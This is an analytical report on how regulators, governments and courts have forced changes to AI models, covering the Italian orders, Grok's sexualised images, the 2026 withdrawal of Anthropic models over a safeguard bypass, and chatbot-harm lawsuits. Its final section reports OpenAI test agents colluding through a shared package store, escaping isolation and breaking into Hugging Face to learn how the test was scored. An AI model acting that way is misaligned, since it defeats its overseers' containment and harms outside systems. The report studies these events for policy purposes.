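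On paper, this is a more direct power to correct models than any the EU has used. But the Measures also ban content that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the state, and the authorities decide what those terms cover. An official can use the same duty to stop a model from inventing medical advice or from accurately describing a political protest. China's law is therefore good evidence that a state can require retraining, but much weaker evidence that the people affected by a model can require it.

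### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Before any AI law applied in Europe, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used privacy law against chatbots. It acted against the companion app Replika in February 2023 and against ChatGPT on 30 March, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. The order followed a software fault on 20 March that exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training on people's data, that ChatGPT stated falsehoods about real people, and that nothing kept young children from using it.

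OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. In April the Garante listed what the company would have to do to return, and service resumed on 28 April, about four weeks after the block. By then OpenAI had published clearer information about how it used data, added a form for Europeans to object to their data being used in training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15m, and the company challenged the fine in court.

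The Garante's order worked quickly, but it mostly changed the service around the model. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not yet correct false statements about individuals. It offered to delete their data instead, and did not announce any retraining. The order's main effect on the model was probably indirect, because people who objected could keep their data out of later versions.

The Garante's action against the Chinese company DeepSeek was faster still but achieved less. On 28 January 2025 it asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek's apps disappeared from Italian app stores the next day. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Some people in Italy could reportedly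 still reach the chatbot through its website. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, so people in Italy could run a copy without sending data to China. Running the model this way would have met the Garante's main concern, but an order to DeepSeek could not have removed a fault from copies that others already held.

### The response to Grok's sexualised images

The Grok case of early 2026 tested more regulators at once. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began using Grok to digitally undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so the true number could be higher or lower.

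Governments reacted within days. On 2 January India gave X 72 hours to act. On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on its network to paying customers, which reduced use but left the fault in place for those customers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for any user. It also said it would block Grok from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days and Indonesia after about three weeks.

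It is hard to tell which of these pressures led X to act, because they came at the same time and alongside public outrage. X probably only added filters and limits, since it did not describe any retraining. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they told it the person had not consented.

The European Commission was slower. It ordered X to preserve documents about Grok on 8 January and opened a formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle treats it as still undecided on 3 December, more than ten months later. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act had mentioned Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X was legally required to notice the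 danger, but it also decided which of its services to examine.

An EU ban on AI systems designed to produce child abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The AI Office will probably enforce it against Grok, since the Commission says the Office supervises AI systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model and those built into very large platforms. Vergnolle doubts that more rules will help if the Commission does not enforce the existing ones. Her doubt seems justified here, because child abuse images were already illegal and most of the delay came after people already knew what Grok was doing. The ban mainly settles who is responsible for the tool that makes the images.

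### State laws in the United States

American state laws on the most advanced models mostly require developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1m per violation. The act gives no one the power to order a model stopped. A bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

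It does, however, penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. That duty depends on what the developer promises. Anthropic has dropped its earlier promise to withdraw inadequately protected models, so California cannot hold the company to that promise.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor brought the law closer to California's, which focuses on disclosure.

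Since August 2025, Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Because the law bans a use of AI rather than a model, regulators can stop a therapy chatbot without evaluating its model, but the same model can still respond to the same worries in a general-purpose product.

State officials can also use older laws. On 16 January 2026, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter about Grok's images, relying on laws about intimate images and unfair business practices rather than the law on frontier models. The federal order that withdrew two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 did not rest on state law.

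### Blocked in one country or changed everywhere

A regulator's order normally applies only in the regulator's own territory. The developer can comply by leaving that territory, by changing the service there, or by changing the model for everybody.

| Case | What the authority did | Time taken | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Ordered a halt to processing Italians' data | Blocked in about a day, restored after four weeks | Notices, age question, objection form for Europeans |
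| DeepSeek in Italy | Ordered the same | Apps gone before the order | None to the model |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked access | Blocks lifted after 12 days to three weeks | New limits on editing pictures of real people |
| Grok in the EU | Opened an investigation | Undecided after more than ten months | None clearly due to the investigation |
| OpenAI and Anthropic in the EU | Requested information | Replies under assessment in December 2026 | None clearly due to the requests |

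Blocking is the quickest remedy because it requires no agreement on what is wrong with the model. But it also cuts off users who had no complaint, and they can often get around it with software that disguises their location. If a country has 3% of a model's users, blocking the model there leaves the fault in place for the other 97%, unless losing those users leads the developer to fix it.

A developer can limit a correction to certain countries by applying a filter based on the user's location, as X said it would for images that are illegal only in some places. This is easier than building a different brake for each country, which a carmaker would find expensive. Location filters suit faults on which countries reasonably disagree, but when a fault harms people everywhere, they let the developer correct the model only where somebody forces it to.

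A large market has more leverage. The EU has about 450 million people, so a developer may find it cheaper to change a model worldwide than to maintain a separate European version or leave the market. But even a recall under Article 93 would apply only to the European market, so the developer could keep offering the model elsewhere.

These limits matter least for a model such as the lender's. The lender, its records and the applicants it refuses are usually all in one country, and a lender that wants to keep its customers there cannot avoid an order by leaving. A national authority would only need to make one company stop using the underlying model in this way, not change the model everywhere.

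## The US government's 2026 actions against Anthropic

Congress has not passed a law for recalling AI models, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two of its models worldwide within hours. The department used export law, which Congress had written mainly to control goods, software and technical data leaving the country. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over whether the company could limit how the armed forces used its model Claude. Both disputes were about who controls a deployed model, and the public had little say in either.

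### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

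Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter and withdraws both models that evening |
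| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality while people were using the models. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. A location filter, like the one X promised for Grok, would not have been enough, because the order covered foreign nationals in the United States but not Americans abroad.

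More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. When Commerce lifted the controls four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including those abroad.

### The dispute over the danger

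On the evening of the order, Anthropic published its objections in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that Commerce's letter gave no details of its concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "narrow" bypass. The technique had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for faults this small, no leading developer could release anything.

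Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass that could make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

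Anthropic probably did refuse to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Bove cites a separate Politico report that officials had asked the company to do so and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. It is much less clear that Anthropic refused to repair the bypass. Neither of its public statements mentions a request for a repair, and it produced one during the suspension. This proves that Anthropic could fix the bypass, but not that it would have done so as quickly without the order.

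Anthropic has the better-supported case about the danger. If cheaper models can do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the comparison covered only what was in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried that the bypass would lead to other bypasses that exposed more of the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic reports that government testers have since agreed that its safeguards are extremely strong.

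The government may also have had a reason that neither side discussed. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

Hoefer distinguishes two grounds on which a government might restrict a model. The first is that the model lets an adversary do more than existing tools allow, and the second is that it has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence works only if the government relies on the first. The second is easier to administer, because officials do not need to know what every other model can do, and it lets them act before an ability spreads too widely to be recalled. However, it could justify restricting almost any advanced model. The argument for acting early is also weaker for a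 model like Fable 5, which Anthropic can still filter or withdraw, than for one with published weights.

### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic fixed the fault by training a new classifier, a kind of filter it already used on Fable 5. According to the company, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

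That figure applies to only one bypass technique, and an attacker could try that technique repeatedly. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But Anthropic can block an account that keeps trying, and it says any answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

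Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor bypass exposes only harmless behaviour. It believes the bypasses found so far reached only this safety margin. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so it mostly affects programmers. Anthropic has not said how many more it blocks, so outsiders cannot judge whether the repair was worth the disruption.

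Commerce also obtained commitments from Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

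Anthropic has also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a shared scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure. If the government adopted such a scale and said which scores would lead to which restrictions, developers could predict when it would act.

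### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company that a particular export now requires a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered this legal basis plausible, although he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon.

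Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country and did not identify the military use it feared. Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

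The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company in Texas shows a controlled design to an engineer from India, the law treats this as an export to India. But the rule applies only when a company releases technology, and it is unclear what a company releases when someone uses a chatbot.

The weights are the clearest candidate for control, but Fable 5's users never receive them. A control on the weights alone would have affected only people such as Anthropic's foreign employees, including some researchers who might have been needed to repair the fault.

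Rozenshtein suggests that the regulations might instead cover the model's answers, since they apply to information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items. An answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks might fit that description. But most answers would not, and Commerce had restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers.

The Harvard Law Review essay gives several reasons to doubt the remaining possibility, that access to the model is itself a release. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not the machine-readable version of a program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from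 it.

Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. The argument has some force, but as with the machine-readable program, the possibility of reconstructing something does not normally count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote use of controlled American technology, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover such use.

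Commerce therefore had a reasonable case for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use, which was what mattered to customers. A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, might have settled the question. Legion asked the court to cancel the order. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

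Legion dropped the case after access returned, its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suspension lasted 19 days, and Legion took 11 of them to file. The government can therefore withdraw a model and restore it before a judge rules on whether the withdrawal was legal, leaving that question unresolved for the next order.

### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits

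*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the Pentagon's history with Anthropic. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been a satisfied customer. It began using Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, in March 2025 and signed an agreement worth up to $200m that July. Anthropic's terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

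In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

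The Justice Department later described a much narrower ban in court, under which contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the supply chain risk label, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A government can evidently put heavy commercial pressure on a developer even when its legal power turns out to be limited.

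### Whether Anthropic could switch off the military's copy

The court papers confirm that officials worried about a supplier's control over a deployed model. In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

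Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do what Michael feared, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Once the company delivers a model to the department or its contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It can replace the model only by supplying a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. Anthropic also had no technical way to prevent the two forbidden uses.

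Michael also had a more practical objection. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. A commander might reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call to a company, even if the company could not interfere with the software. But the department could have dealt with this by negotiating different terms or choosing another supplier.

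Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from the public in an evening, but it would have needed the department's help to withdraw a faulty Claude Gov. The administration made such limits on companies a general aim in a memorandum on AI and national security issued on 5 June. According to Just Security, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that national security staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

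This is almost the opposite of O'Brien and colleagues' advice that developers keep control of access. Both positions are sensible for whoever relies on the control. An army cannot risk losing a system during an operation, but somebody has to be able to act if the developer finds a dangerous fault. A contract could require the developer to report faults and the department to respond by a deadline. Without such a duty, the public would rely on the department to correct a model that the department might prefer to leave alone.

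### Two courts and two laws

The department had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company had to challenge the use of each in a different court. It sued in both on 9 March.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Relevant risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
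| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | Government retaliated against Anthropic | Exclusion resulted from the refused contract term |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Officials had praised the company for two years while the same limits were in force, and did not mention a supply chain risk until the argument became public. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin said the department could choose any supplier, but could not impose a penalty meant for saboteurs.

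By then the government had changed its argument. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), its lawyers said at a July hearing that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the department to evaluate. If so, the department could not evaluate models from Anthropic's competitors either.

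Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington upheld the other label. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives were irrelevant under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that it still shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The department would need new versions because it could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

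The judges were right that control over future versions matters, because a customer that has to keep upgrading depends on the developer's next decision even if nobody can change the current copy. But every AI developer shapes its models through training, so this reasoning could apply to any of them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the government's terms and risking the label. In her view, the law covered deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract.

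Defenders of the Pentagon think the developer's control is the real problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to label the supplier a security risk, which can also drive away customers who have no objection to the supplier's terms.

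On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, the label under the 2018 law remains in force and the one under Section 3252 does not.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

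In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners and delayed the public launch because the government had asked it to, though it had not received an order, according to Sobhan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that the company did not consider this process quite optimal. President Trump had signed an executive order that month inviting developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them.

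The delay was temporary. Later that summer, OpenAI was recommending a version of GPT-5.6 to its API customers. A request like this can be more flexible than an order and is easier to undo. But it gives customers even less to challenge, because the decision is formally the company's own. Two of Anthropic's models were still suspended when OpenAI had to decide, so it had reason to doubt that complying was entirely voluntary.

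### Government control and public control

The government has a serious democratic argument. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. A company that forbids a lawful military use imposes its own judgement on an elected government, and another company's judgement might be worse.

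But officials can control a model without giving the public control over it. Neither the people a cyberattack might have harmed nor the customers who lost the model had any part in the June decision. Amazon could take its concerns to the White House, while Legion had to sue. Voters could in principle punish the government for a bad decision, but they would first need to know what it was based on.

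The public had a direct interest in one of the limits in the Pentagon's case, because Americans would be the targets of any mass surveillance. Anthropic's contract protected them, and the department wanted to end that protection. The protection was fragile because the department could buy from another supplier, and Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Only a law against such surveillance would bind the government whichever model it used, and citizens could try to influence that law through their representatives.

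The litigation at least made more of the Pentagon dispute public. To defend the label, the government had to produce Michael's memorandum and his emails with Amodei, so Lin could compare the official reasons with what officials had written at the time. The June order never went through that process. On 10 June, Amodei had called for a legal power to block dangerous models, with outside testing and protection against political favouritism. Two days later, Commerce already had enough practical power to withdraw a model, but the safeguards he wanted did not exist.

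People outside the United States had even less influence. Allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems lost access because of a decision they had no vote in. Some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. Having the same power over its own AI would protect Europe from Washington's decisions, but Europeans would still need a way to challenge their own officials' decisions.

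## Lawsuits, settlements and court orders that reach a model

People harmed by a model can sue without waiting for an official to act. Where no AI law lets officials recall a model, they can also sue or negotiate a settlement under older consumer and privacy laws. A court could then order the developer to delete or change the model. So far, the clearest deletion orders have come from settlements, and developers made the best-known changes to chatbots while families were suing, without a court order.

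### Deleting a model because of its data

Algorithmic disgorgement requires a company to destroy a model it built with data it had no right to use. Ordinary disgorgement requires a wrongdoer to give up the profits of the wrong. If a company had to delete only the data, it could keep the product it had made from them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used algorithmic disgorgement in several settlements.

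| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and models built with users' images | Sworn statement |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | They collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data, and any models or algorithms built with them | Sworn statement |
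| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images, and any models or algorithms derived from them | Sworn statement, and written confirmation sought from outside recipients |

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used some of its customers' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. The order gave it 90 days to delete the models. By then the company had renamed itself Paravision and said that its newest model, released in September 2020, used no Ever customers' data. The deletion therefore probably did little harm to its business. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, also paid a $1.5m penalty over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children.

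The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was mainly about what its face recognition system did. Between 2012 and 2020, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused some of the customers. The FTC treated this as an unfair practice and also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. This is the closest precedent for the refused loan applicant, because the FTC acted on a system's errors without any customer having to prove an individual loss. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, so the order prevented its return rather than ending its use.

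Anyone who lies in a sworn statement can be prosecuted, and breaking an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Neither penalty helps if the company overlooks a backup by mistake. Engineers also keep what they learned from building the model, and deletion may miss a second model trained on the first one's answers. If the developer has published the weights, other people will still have copies.

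The orders covered models built "in whole or in part" with the data, which suits a small face recognition system but would be drastic for a large language model. A developer that unlawfully obtained 100 million of the trillion tokens it trained on would have to delete the whole model because of 0.01% of the data, and might then spend months building a replacement with the same faults in its behaviour. All three companies agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose such an order on a company that resisted.

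### Attempts to delete language models

The privacy group EPIC (2024) asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and seek the "deletion, disgorgement, or destruction" of biased or improperly obtained data and models. There is no public sign that the FTC has sought this. No public order since the start of 2025 appears to have made a leading developer delete a language model.

Copyright law also lets American judges order the destruction of unlawful copies and of articles used to make them. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models and training sets that contained its work. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors required the company to destroy its pirated book files but not the models it had trained.

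Whether a judge can order a model's destruction may depend on whether its weights count as a copy of the works it was trained on. Two European courts gave different answers within a week in November 2025. The High Court in London ruled against Getty Images on this point because Stable Diffusion's weights did not store its photographs. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, treated the memorised text as a copy, and prohibited OpenAI from storing it. The facts differed, since the Munich plaintiff could retrieve the lyrics with simple questions. The Munich approach applies copyright law to text memorised in a model's weights, but it protects the owner of that text, not someone harmed by the model's behaviour.

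### Deaths and mental health crises

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She claimed the company designed its chatbots to seem like real people, failed to warn families, and sold a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's answers as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle this and several similar cases, as did Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. The companies did not publish the terms.

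The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT cultivated a relationship with him while drawing him away from people who could have helped. Besides damages, they asked for age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

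Other plaintiffs are adults or their families. In the *A.Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025), a man with no history of mental illness blames ChatGPT for a crisis that damaged his finances and reputation. Jacob Irwin spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals after coming to believe in a theory of faster-than-light travel, according to the *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025). The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing on GPT-4o into a week. Alice Carrier's mother seeks an injunction as well as damages in the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). The plaintiffs would have to prove that the design of ChatGPT caused these harms, which is difficult when a user was already unwell or had other troubles.

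No court ordered any of the changes in the next table. The third column counts time from Garcia's suit for Character.AI's changes and from the Raines' suit for OpenAI's.

| Change | Date | Time since the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI adds crisis messages and announces other protections for minors | October 2024 | Same day |
| Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | December 2024 | 7 weeks |
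| OpenAI introduces parental controls | September 2025 | 5 weeks |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | 13 months |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | February 2026 | 6 months |

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s is the best evidence that lawsuits influenced a developer, because the company gave up part of its business. But it was also facing bad publicity and questions from regulators, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's retirement to low use.

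OpenAI had another reason to listen to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office was reviewing the company's restructuring plan. A month after the Raines sued, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Sam Altman and thought OpenAI was working urgently on changes, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

Some plaintiffs ask a judge to act before trial. In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. He was in custody but due for release. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that she wanted an injunction to stop OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT, among other changes. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she also asked for an emergency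 order requiring OpenAI to preserve the man's chat logs and give them to her.

Preserving one man's logs is a precise task that OpenAI could complete in a day. A ban on therapy would affect every user, and a judge would have to decide when sympathetic conversation becomes therapy. OpenAI would probably enforce the ban with a filter, which, like other filters, would miss some therapy and flag some conversations that aren't therapy.

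### The Hugging Face break-in

California's largest case against OpenAI concerns how the company tests its models. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit known software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents that caused problems ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

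About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers.

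METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

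OpenAI's own technical report identifies earlier chances to stop the agents:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff find agents using an improvised message board but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the package store, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents find another way out |
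| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI links it to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI could have ended the test on 27 June, and it had some evidence of a problem. Faster shutdown software would not have changed the decision not to stop, because the staff on duty did not think stopping was necessary and the leaders responsible for security incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board.

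### What California wants from OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its precautions, and that its dangerous testing is a public nuisance. He says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that OpenAI learned of its role in the attack from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, the company detected the activity itself and then informed Hugging Face.

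Bonta wants an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). He also seeks disgorgement, which here means giving up profits. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, says the aim is to make OpenAI change its business practices.

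The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

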